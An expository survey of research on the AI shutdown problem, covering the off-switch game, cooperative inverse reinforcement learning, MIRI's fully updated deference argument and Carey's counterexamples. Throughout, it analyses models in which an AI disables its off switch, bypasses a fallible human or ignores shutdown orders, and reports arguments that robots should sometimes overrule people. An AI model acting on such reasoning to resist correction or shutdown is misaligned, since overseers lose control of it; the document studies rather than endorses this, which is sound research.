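In *The Off-Switch Problem*, a University of Amsterdam lecture given in 2023 or later, Nalisnick put the 2015 paper, "Corrigibility", first in a sequence of three works, followed by *The Off-Switch Game* and a 2023 paper on human control. He asked how to design incentives so that an agent will accept shutdown even if it has to give up many future rewards. His slides also include a three-step scenario with the same structure as the model Soares and colleagues used to pose the problem.

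## The off-switch game: an answer from Berkeley

The most direct formal reply to "Corrigibility" came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. They released *The Off-Switch Game* as a preprint in 2016 and published it in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. The shutdown problem, which had entered the field through a workshop, had reached the main programme of a major conference within three years.

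In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave two reasons for the work. "Corrigibility" had inspired the group, and they wanted to translate some of its ideas into their own framework. Russell, his doctoral adviser, had also been talking to AI researchers about existential risk, and people kept saying that a dangerous system can simply be turned off. The group thought this overlooked a fairly clear fact about incentives that is easy to state in English and not hard to show mathematically. Asked whether the paper had convinced the people it was aimed at, Hadfield-Menell said "Not really" and that he thought they had moved on to other concerns.

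### What the model keeps and what it changes

The off-switch game keeps the basic setup of the shutdown problem, in which a robot has a task, a human can switch it off, and the robot can disable the switch. Its designers want it to accept shutdown and still be useful. A machine that turns itself off at once is corrigible, but it can't do its task. In the abstract of his 2016 talk at MIRI, Hadfield-Menell called an agent functional if it can perform non-trivial tasks.

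In *The Off Switch*, the slides for that talk, Hadfield-Menell traced the difficulty to how the robot is designed. A designer installs an off switch because she doesn't yet know whether she will want to use it. But the reward function she writes must give some value to the robot's being off, so the robot will switch itself off if that value is higher than the value of carrying on, and disable the switch if it is lower.

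He considered three repairs. The designer could penalise the robot for shutting itself down, but she would need a list of all the bad actions to penalise. She could also make the robot believe that shutdown always comes at the right time. If that is true, she hardly needs a switch, and if it is false, the robot has a wrong model of the world. The third repair was the 2015 paper's indifference method, but he thought it could not give the robot an incentive to preserve its ability to be shut down.

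Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled a robot that maximises the human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It therefore treats her behaviour, including her use of the off switch, as evidence about what she wants.

A robot's uncertainty about its reward function affects its behaviour only if it can learn more before committing to an action. If it cannot, it does best to average the possible reward functions and act as though that average were certain. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn from the human's decision about whether to switch it off.

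### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The two changes come from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had proposed earlier in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes somebody's behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. Using this method to give a robot its goals has two drawbacks. A robot that watches its owner in the morning might learn to seek coffee for itself, when it should learn that she wants coffee. The method also assumes that she does her task as efficiently as possible, which is often a bad way to teach. To teach the robot to make coffee, she should explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare supplies.

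A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which represents what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$ from the start, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both gain when the robot's estimate of $\theta$ improves, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

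In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. It watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected her to behave this way would conclude that she preferred staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

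The off-switch game is a very small CIRL game. The human's only choice is whether to press the switch, and the robot learns about her utility from what she chooses.

### Three moves and their payoffs

The robot has a particular action in mind, which is worth $U_a$ to the human. The model assumes that she could not write down her whole utility function correctly, but that she can tell, at least roughly, whether this action would be good for her. The robot has only a belief about $U_a$. It moves first and can act at once, wait for the human, or switch itself off. If it waits, it tells her what it would like to do and leaves the switch working. The payoffs, which the two players share, are as follows:

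| The robot's move | The human presses the switch | The human does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Wait for the human | 0 | $U_a$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The utility of switching the robot off is set to zero only as a reference point, so if $U_a$ is negative, the human would be better off with the robot switched off. Acting at once covers any action that bypasses her, including disabling the switch.

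In the game, the robot decides whether the human has any say. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the group wanted to understand a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model had to include an option without oversight.

Let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U_a$. If the robot waits, the action counts only when she allows it, so waiting has an expected value of $E[\pi(U_a)\,U_a]$. Without her, the robot can get $E[U_a]$ by acting or 0 by switching itself off, and it would take the better of the two. The incentive to wait is the difference:

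$$\Delta = E[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{E[U_a],\,0\}$$

When $\Delta$ is positive, the robot does best to wait and leave the switch alone.

### Why the robot waits for a rational human

Suppose the robot believes that its action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and switching itself off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action if it is worth +10 and presses the switch if it is worth −8. Waiting for her decision therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the incentive to wait is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2.

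The 3.2 is the harm she prevents, 0.4 × 8. Compared with switching itself off, the robot gains 6 by waiting, because she lets the good actions through. Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game* states that with a rational human, $\Delta$ is always the smaller of these two quantities:

$$\Delta = \min\{E[U_a \mid U_a>0]\Pr(U_a>0),\; E[-U_a \mid U_a<0]\Pr(U_a<0)\}$$

Neither quantity can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. If it gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, both quantities are positive, and waiting is strictly better than either alternative. Even a robot that was 99% sure the action was worth +10 would still wait, though its incentive would shrink to 0.01 × 8 = 0.08.

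The result mirrors a theorem in decision theory about the value of information. Someone who gets free information before making a decision cannot expect to do worse, because they can ignore it, and can expect to do better whenever it might change their decision. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from a rational human's choice whether $U_a$ is positive or negative. In the example, the robot can expect 2.8 without that information and 6 with it, so the information is worth 3.2, which equals the robot's incentive to wait.

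A corollary shows that when the robot is completely certain of $U_a$, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. If the robot knows that its action is worth +10 and the human wrongly presses the switch once in a hundred times, waiting lowers its expected payoff by 0.1 and gives it no new information, so it will bypass her. If the human never errs, waiting and acting are equally good.

### A switch that works by chance

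The argument depends on a connection between the human's decision and the quality of the action. In the example, a rational human presses the switch 40% of the time, because the action is bad 40% of the time. Suppose instead that lightning trips the switch equally often, regardless of the action's value, so the robot can learn nothing about the action from the switch. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, compared with 6 when the human is rational. Acting at once has an expected value of 2.8, so the robot prefers to act.

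If the human decides at random whether to press the off switch, the expected value of waiting is a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off. Waiting is therefore never worth more than the better of those two options, whatever the probability of a press.

If a press is mere chance from the robot's point of view, the designer can make the robot leave its switch alone without wanting to use it only by making the two outcomes equally valuable, so that the robot is indifferent between them. The bonus and penalty that Soares and colleagues examined are a means of producing this indifference. Their agent takes its normal utility function $U_N$ as given, so a press gives it no evidence about whether $U_N$ is mistaken. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that this was a key assumption of the 2015 model and that indifference was the solution that followed from it. He said that which of the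 two results applies to future systems would depend on what those systems believe.

### Humans who make mistakes

A person who makes mistakes falls between the rational human and the lightning. Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong decision 40% of the time. She allows a good action with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 8 = 2.32. This is less than the expected 2.8 from acting at once, so the robot bypasses her. It would wait for her if she erred less than about 35% of the time.

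The limit depends on how sure the robot is. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, it bypasses any human who errs more than about 0.8% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought a machine should sometimes behave this way. Their example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They considered it irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car can be almost certain what to do, and a toddler could hardly recognise a problem with its driving, let alone respond sensibly. They added that this clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the problem is the child's limited ability to reason.

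Theorem 2 makes the trade-off exact for a robot whose belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The slope $\pi'(U_a)$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it becomes slightly better. Its average roughly measures how well her decisions track her interests. $C$ is a correction, in which she overrules the robot's best guess by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The first term is what the robot gains from the connection between her corrections and $U_a$, and the second is what it would lose from them if there were no connection.

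With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, the first term is about 0.70 and the second about 0.31 for a rational human, so the incentive to wait is about 0.4. If the human decides by coin toss instead, the slope is zero and so is the first term. She overrules the robot half the time, so the second term is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is −0.5. If the slope is negative on average, so that she tends to stop good actions more often than bad ones, waiting is never the best choice.

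To represent ordinary mistakes, the group used a "noisily rational" human, who is likely to err only when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}}$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more random her decisions are. With $\beta$ equal to 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 5 more than 99% of the time. The 2016 slides by Hadfield-Menell conclude that as the human becomes less reliable, the robot has to be less certain if it is to remain corrigible. (The published proof sketch of Theorem 2 swaps the cases for positive and negative $\mu$, but the theorem itself is correct.)

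*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) grew out of one of the MIRIx workshops, a series that MIRI supported. It criticises the normal distribution and this model of human error as typically unrealistic, and replaces them with a rule that covers any belief and any pattern of mistakes. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics.

### The price of uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that designers should not maximize a robot's uncertainty to make it defer, because a robot with no idea what the human wants cannot choose anything useful to propose.

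They modelled a designer who builds a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how much customers' preferences vary, and she expects the robot to receive an imprecise signal of what this customer wants. If she programs the robot to believe that the signal is less reliable than it is, the robot has more incentive to wait. But the robot produces the most value for the customer when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies, and any further uncertainty reduces that value. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it must also decide which one to propose to the customer.

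The group inferred that oversight would probably become harder to ensure as an AI system's decisions became more complex. They advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

### The game and the five conditions of 2015

The first condition was that the agent should shut down when somebody presses the button. The off-switch game meets this condition by construction, because a press ends the game once the robot has chosen to wait. The model still gives the robot a reason to obey. If a rational human presses the switch, the robot's proposed action must have been bad for her, so a robot that works for her would prefer to be off.

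The second condition was that the agent should have no incentive to prevent a press. The off-switch game goes further than Soares and colleagues had asked, because a robot with a reliable enough human has an incentive to keep the switch working. Their indifferent agent would give up nothing to keep its button working, while the robot in the example would give up anything less than 3.2. This is probably the Berkeley model's most important advance, because such a robot also has a reason to repair a broken switch, which Soares and colleagues had wanted from a corrigible agent.

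But the second condition also covers manipulation, and the robot in the game has no move to talk the human out of pressing the switch. In an earlier version of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study whether the robot would manipulate its source of information. They expected it to have no incentive to mislead the human, because of the close connection with the value of information.

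The third condition ruled out any incentive to get the switch pressed. The game can represent only part of this condition, because the robot has no move that provokes the human into pressing the switch. The robot in the example satisfies that part, since it prefers waiting to switching itself off by a margin of 6. It also avoids the coin-toss failure of the 2015 agent. It gets 0 when the human switches it off, with no compensation, so it cannot erase a bad outcome by shutting down.

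The game leaves out the fourth condition, that any subagents and successors must also obey shutdown commands. The robot cannot build another machine, copy itself or rewrite its code, and nothing it has started can keep running after the human presses the off switch. One could extend the reasoning of Theorem 1 to such cases. A robot that is unsure whether its construction machinery should keep going would benefit if the human could stop the machinery as well, and it might give up something to make that possible. This is plausible, but the paper neither models nor proves it. *Human Control* (2023) cites *The Off-Switch Game* when it credits CIRL with satisfying all of the 2015 criteria in some toy problems, but a game without subagents cannot show that CIRL satisfies the fourth.

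The model has no counterpart to the fifth condition, that the agent should otherwise maximise its normal goal $U_N$, because the robot has no $U_N$. It maximises its best estimate of the human's actual utility. This changes its behaviour even before anybody touches the switch, since it stops to ask in cases where an agent with a fixed goal would act. The Berkeley group required only that the robot be functional, in place of the fifth condition.

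This replacement helps with a question that "Corrigibility" left open, which is how much an agent should sacrifice to preserve its shutdown behaviour. In the off-switch game, the robot should sacrifice up to $\Delta$, a numerical answer that applies at least to the robot's own switch.

The model also does not use the shutdown utility function $U_S$. It assigns a value of 0 to the robot being off, without specifying what counts as shutting down.

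### Limits the authors acknowledged

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their game to the prisoner's dilemma, an abstract model of many more complicated situations. They listed several complications they had left out: disabling the switch might have a downside for the robot, the human might not fully understand what the robot planned to do, and there might be more than one human. In a footnote, they added that a robot would still need an off switch even if it knew the human's utility function perfectly, because the human might know some fact about the world that the robot lacked and see that its plan would end in disaster.

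"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges an important limitation, which is that the robot learns about the human's utility only from her decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to act. In the example, a robot that could learn for itself whether its action was good would get 6 with or without a working switch. Waiting for a rational human would have no advantage, and waiting for one who sometimes made mistakes would be worse than bypassing her.

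The game also lasts only one round. The authors planned to study longer interactions, and robots whose model of the human is wrong. Over several rounds a robot learns, so its uncertainty falls. Hadfield-Menell examined this in a later paper with Smitha Milli, which he described to AXRP as effectively a multi-round off-switch game. In the same interview, he conceded that a robot that had eliminated its uncertainty through correct inference would not need an off switch. He concluded that it is probably a mistake to build systems that end up as fully rational agents.

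*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) relaxes the assumption that the human and the robot have the same information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts that version, adding a small set of separate utilities to guarantee corrigibility and a formal test of whether the off switch still works. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), there has been little progress in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible since Soares and colleagues set out their conditions.

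## Objections to the off-switch game's answer

The main objection to the Berkeley answer predates it. In 2015, Soares and colleagues considered and rejected, in a few paragraphs, the idea of an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. They agreed that such an agent can appear to change its preferences as it learns. But programmers have to write the rule it uses to work out from its observations what it ought to do. If they get that rule wrong, the agent has the same reason to resist correction as an agent with a fixed goal.

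In their example, which they admitted was too simple, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and expect to control it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent does have an incentive to learn, for instance, whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction. But it will resist when the programmers try to turn it off so that it stops drugging people. It learns from their protest only that they are currently dissatisfied, and its goal implies that it should respond by giving them more drugs.

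The agent is uncertain about which drug to use, but it is certain that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise. In the off-switch game, the robot can't have the wrong goal, because the game defines that goal as the human's actual utility and assumes that her decision about the switch is evidence of it.

### Fully updated deference

MIRI later worked this objection out in more detail in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online article whose text dates itself to 2017. It concerns an AI that accepts shutdown because its programmers know something about its goal that it does not. The argument starts by granting the Berkeley approach most of what it needs:

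1. The AI has several candidate utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, and gives each some probability of being the true one.
2. No single outcome is nearly ideal for all of them, so the AI cannot satisfy them all at once.
3. The AI believes that people act on the true one. If $U_2$ is true, for example, people left to themselves will bring about something that $U_2$ rates fairly highly.

Suppose the AI starts to act on $U_1$ and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. By the third premise, this is evidence against $U_1$, so the AI now gives $U_2$ and $U_3$ a probability of one half each. If the best outcome for the true function is worth 10 and the best outcome for the other is worth 0, maximizing either function has an expected value of 5, and so does an even compromise. If people on their own would achieve 6, the AI does best to let them shut it down. This holds even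 if they are much less capable than the AI, as long as they do better than its guess. With hundreds of candidates instead of two, a guess would be worth far less, and the case for shutdown would be stronger.

However, the AI can also avoid shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act on what it has learned. If the delay reduces the payoff by 1, this plan is worth 9, which is better than 6. The AI has this reason to resist shutdown even before it finishes learning, as long as it foresees that it could finish.

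Once the AI has learned all it can, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and behaves as if it had a fixed goal. This would not be a problem if the AI had learned the right utility function, so the objection also assumes that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would probably lead the AI to a goal far from what they value. The programmers would then face the 2015 problem of a capable agent that has the wrong goal and a reason to stop them from changing it. The agent would also have a reason to stop them from changing the learning rule.

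A designer could try to make the AI believe that it will never find out which function is true. This conflicts with the third premise, because if people's behaviour depends on the true function, the AI can learn about it by watching them. If their behaviour doesn't depend on it, an attempt to shut the AI down gives it no information about the function, so it has no reason to defer. People might also behave in a way that suits all the remaining candidate functions fairly well, but a more capable AI could probably find something that suits those functions even better.

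The article suggests looking for an AI that expects its own reasoning about its goal to go wrong, even after accounting for that expectation. It compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, who predicts a man's choices very well, has told him that he will turn out to have chosen wrongly whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo. MIRI offered the comparison as a direction for research and had no working design.

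A reader's comment below the article argues that the comparison of options undervalues shutdown. People who shut down an AI would probably repair it or build a better one rather than carry on without one, so the AI should value shutdown at more than the 6 that people could achieve alone. How much more depends on whether the AI trusts its successor.

### The reply from Berkeley

Russell's response became public in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that quotes an exchange between him and Yudkowsky. The post illustrates MIRI's argument with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but does not know the colour. The AI has a reason to accept shutdown only until somebody tells it the colour.

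Russell replied that this AI is completely certain of something false, which can happen only if its designers gave every alternative a probability of zero from the start. He said they should instead begin with a weak prior, an initial belief that rules out as little as possible. The AI would then act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If the prior excluded the exact truth but included a function that differed from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible utility, which is probably far more than they would achieve by themselves.

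Russell also questioned the additional option of continuing to observe, arguing that this is itself an action the AI can propose in the off-switch game. If people might object, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to wait for their decision. If observing is certain to be harmless, Russell saw nothing to worry about.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. The AI can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expected any learning rule that anyone could now state to end up far from human values. An AI with a perfect rule would not need correction, but people still could not correct it. If the programmers had left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

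Russell and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Russell compared learning values to computing the square root of a very long number, where writing a correct algorithm is progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct.

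Neither side seems to have refuted the other. MIRI's argument does not contradict the theorems about the off-switch game, which assume that the human's choice is informative and that the robot cannot learn in any other way. Russell's reply shows only that designers can avoid giving an AI a bad prior, not that an AI with one would accept correction. But Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility as protection against designers' mistakes, and uncertainty about utility does not provide that protection when the mistake is in the prior. Some people doubted the Berkeley approach for other reasons. A contributor to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* did not find fully updated deference "very compelling" but still rejected the approach for very powerful AI.

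### A rational human with random preferences

Other critics accepted the setting of the off-switch game and examined its mathematics. Game theory normally assumes that all players are rational, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had modeled a fallible human with a formula for how often she allows an action. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Tobias Wängberg and colleagues replaced her with a rational player whose utility function is random. With some probability she wants what is good for her, and otherwise the exact opposite.

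Treating a mistaken human as someone with opposite preferences loses no generality in this game, because she can only press the switch or not press it, and a mistake is always the choice that a person with opposite preferences would make. (With three options, it need not be.) The robot therefore faces four possible situations, since its action may be good or bad and the human may be rational or "anti-rational". She and the robot have the same payoffs when she is rational, but one player's gain is the other's loss when she is anti-rational.

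The robot can now compare its options using five numbers: the probability $p$ that its action is good, the average benefit $g$ if it is good, the average harm $b$ if it is bad, the probability $r_g$ that the human correctly allows a good action, and the probability $r_b$ that she correctly stops a bad one. It prefers waiting to acting at once when

$$(1-p)\,r_b\,b \;>\; p\,(1-r_g)\,g$$

The left side is the harm she can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the benefit she can be expected to lose by stopping good actions. (The printed theorem confuses the probabilities of correct and mistaken decisions, and this version follows its proof.)

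For example, a robot might propose an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. A careless supervisor allows 95% of good actions but stops only half of the bad ones. She prevents an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.6 and loses an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.3, so the robot has a clear reason to wait for her. A nervous supervisor stops 95% of bad actions but also half of the good ones. She prevents 3.04 and loses 3.00, so the robot has only a slight reason to wait. If she allowed 49% of good actions instead of 50%, the robot would bypass her. The original formula for human error could not represent this difference between careless and nervous people.

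Wängberg and colleagues did without the 2016 paper's assumptions that the robot's belief follows a bell curve and that the human is noisily rational. They still assumed that the human knows what the action is worth and that the game lasts one round. The five numbers are also the robot's beliefs, so a robot that wrongly thinks its supervisor is nervous will bypass a good supervisor.

### Obedience and performance

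The Berkeley group itself took up the problem of wrong beliefs. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and chooses whether to follow it. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as the strength, temperature and price of a cup of coffee. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken.

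"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward it can expect compared with a robot that follows every order. A robot can therefore have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys. The paper proves that the best possible robot, given a correct model of the human, never does worse than a blindly obedient one. It is blindly obedient itself only if the human is perfectly rational.

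Suppose somebody always prefers coffee but asks for tea by mistake one morning in ten. An obedient robot brings her the wrong drink 10% of the time, while a robot that has learned her preference brings coffee every day and follows only 90% of her orders. As the robot in the model learns, it moves towards obeying only the orders that are best for her. It gains more in the end when the person makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn her preferences because her orders are less reliable evidence of them.

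These results depend on a correct model of the human, and Milli and colleagues thought it "almost certain" that a robot's model of human preferences and behaviour would be wrong. In simulations where the robot chose among ten actions and its model left out some features, it obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. When its model contained irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it would have with the true model and still did better than a blindly obedient robot. They recommended giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

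A robot of this kind follows an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best choice. In one of their examples, there are three actions with two features each, both −1 for the first action, both 0 for the second and both 1 for the third. Whatever the weights, the second action is worth 0 and the other two are worth opposite amounts, so the second is never better than both. The robot therefore never follows an order to take the second action. If that action were shutdown, the robot would not shut down, however often the human ordered it to.

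How the robot infers the weights also matters. The theoretically best robot averages over all possible weights, starting from a prior. A simpler one picks the weights that best explain the orders it has received. Milli and colleagues proved that the simpler robot follows the first order whenever any robot that infers weights would, and behaves the same way even if it is wrong about how error-prone the human is. The best robot lacks both properties, so they suggested that designers might prefer the simpler one.

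"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proposes a way for a robot to test whether its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it been the first. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something and it should stay obedient. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

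### A sign error

Carey (2017) gave the sharpest counterexamples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which appeared in the proceedings of a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. MIRI supported the work. Carey used the model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* but dropped the assumption that the programmers have given the robot the right formula for the human's reward.

In his first game, the robot chooses between a safe route, which is always worth 1, and a risky one, which is worth $2-52\theta$. The human knows $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. The robot can learn about $\theta$ from the human's orders. But there is a one-in-ten chance that a sign error in its code makes it calculate the risky route's value as $2+52\theta$.

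A faulty robot thinks the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that route whatever the human orders and whatever it believes about $\theta$. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which results in a loss of 50 and contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so together they add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The human would therefore be better off without the robot, whatever she orders.

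Carey then added a point on the risky route where the human can order the robot to shut down. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects a higher payoff from continuing and ignores her. It would help if programmers built in a command that the robot must follow at that point. The human could then order the safe route first and shutdown second. A working robot would take the safe route and earn 1, and a faulty one would shut down and earn 0, so the game would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

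The built-in command fails if the robot can get around the point where it applies. A faulty robot has a reason to take such a detour, and the expected loss returns. Carey considered two ways of removing that reason:

- **A large reward for shutdown** makes the faulty robot shut down, but it makes the working robot shut down too, so nobody gains anything from either.
- **Utility indifference**, in a simple version, gives the robot as much for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. It then accepts shutdown if the detour costs it a little. If the detour brings a small benefit, perhaps because the robot can reuse the shutdown button's parts, it avoids the button.

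Together, Carey's games violate the first four of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015. The Berkeley theorems still hold, but they assume that the robot has the correct posterior over $\theta$, the belief it should hold after seeing the human's orders, and that assumption fails here. The faulty robot starts with the right probabilities for $\theta$ but has the wrong formula for what $\theta$ implies, so it misreads every order, and further orders don't bring it closer to the truth.

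Because Carey invented the probabilities, his example shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it would be. Russell's later reply to MIRI also applies here, since this robot gives no probability to having the wrong formula. Carey answered that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, and the theorems protect people only if those approximations contain no serious mistakes. The 2020 research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* later cited Carey for this point, and it treats corrigibility as a research direction in its own right.

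He also found a gap in the proposed test for a bad model. A robot might be unable to tell a good action from a bad one and record both as the same action. If the human always chooses the good one, the robot predicts her choice perfectly and passes the test, but then always performs the bad one. If the good action were shutdown, the robot would ignore every shutdown command while appearing to understand her.

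Carey wanted a small shutdown module that could override the rest of the system and was simple enough for programmers to verify. He wanted the system to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior and reward formula were wrong. He thought it was probably possible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, but he did not do so.

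### Whether a robot should overrule a mistaken human

Everyone in this debate accepted that a robot in the off-switch game may disobey a person who makes mistakes. They disagreed about whether this is good, as Everitt and colleagues noted in their 2018 review. Milli and colleagues saw it as part of the reason to build such a robot, because a robot that obeys every order can never do better than the person giving the orders. They thought a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast for the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

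Carey objected that by the time programmers press the button, the robot has already seen and refused their suggestions, and they think it is malfunctioning. The fault may lie in its understanding of what they want, so a button that works only if that understanding is sound gives them little extra safety. The reader who commented on MIRI's article made a similar distinction between an AI that usually lets people turn it off and a button that leaves the AI no choice, and wanted both.

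The child in the car is a persuasive example because the audience already knows that the car is right. An operator facing a real system that refuses to shut down does not know whether the system is right. The refusal looks the same whether the system has a better estimate of her interests than she does or has a sign error. Milli and colleagues nearly conceded this when they advised that robots err on the side of obedience for now, so the two sides disagreed less about practice than about theory.

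### What later theory settled

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt made the question more precise by formally defining four properties that people might want from a system: obedience, shutdown instructability, shutdown alignment and non-obstruction. They also identified the conditions under which four algorithms guarantee some of these. Researchers could therefore ask which property a design has, instead of arguing over whether it is corrigible.

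Andrew Garber and five colleagues at Russell's centre found a failure that requires no mistakes by anyone, only a difference in what the two players know. In the main example of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant knows whether the code it has received is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and they have these payoffs if the code runs:

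| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell whether she is approving legacy or modern code. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 and refuses, for a payoff of 0. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields an average of (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. Modern code yields (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5, because she refuses it on version 1.0 and approves it on version 2.0. The best plan therefore has the assistant run code without asking her half the time, even though it shares her goal and she is perfectly rational.

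Obvious remedies, such as giving the human more information, can make this problem worse. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best plan has the assistant always ask when the human can see only the first digit of the version number, but ask less often when she can see the whole number. Letting the assistant send her a limited message can also reduce how often it asks. If it can tell her everything it has observed, however, at least one best plan has it always ask.

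Garber and colleagues argued that an assistant that avoids shutdown may still be a problem even when this maximises the human's payoff, because a payoff function may not capture all of her preferences. Their model keeps the assumption that asking her does not itself reduce the payoff, which other researchers had shown was necessary for the original result.

A person's actions may also reveal too little about her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a case in which the same action is best for two different goals. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants only coffee or that she likes coffee and tea equally. If she wants only coffee, she always takes it, and if she likes both, she takes coffee half the time. When the robot sees her take coffee, it can be only two-thirds sure that she wants only coffee, even if she never makes mistakes.

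The broadest criticism is philosophical. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI system that is uncertain about human preferences might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. The Berkeley argument resembles the theorem that free information never hurts, which assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case sometimes does better by its own standards if it avoids evidence, because evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for updating incorrectly, and any such doubt gives it a reason to refuse free information in some situation.

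Neth's other reason is that people send misleading signals, because they lie, deceive themselves or are misheard. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, asking and then doing as she says is worth

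$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\epsilon\times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\epsilon$$

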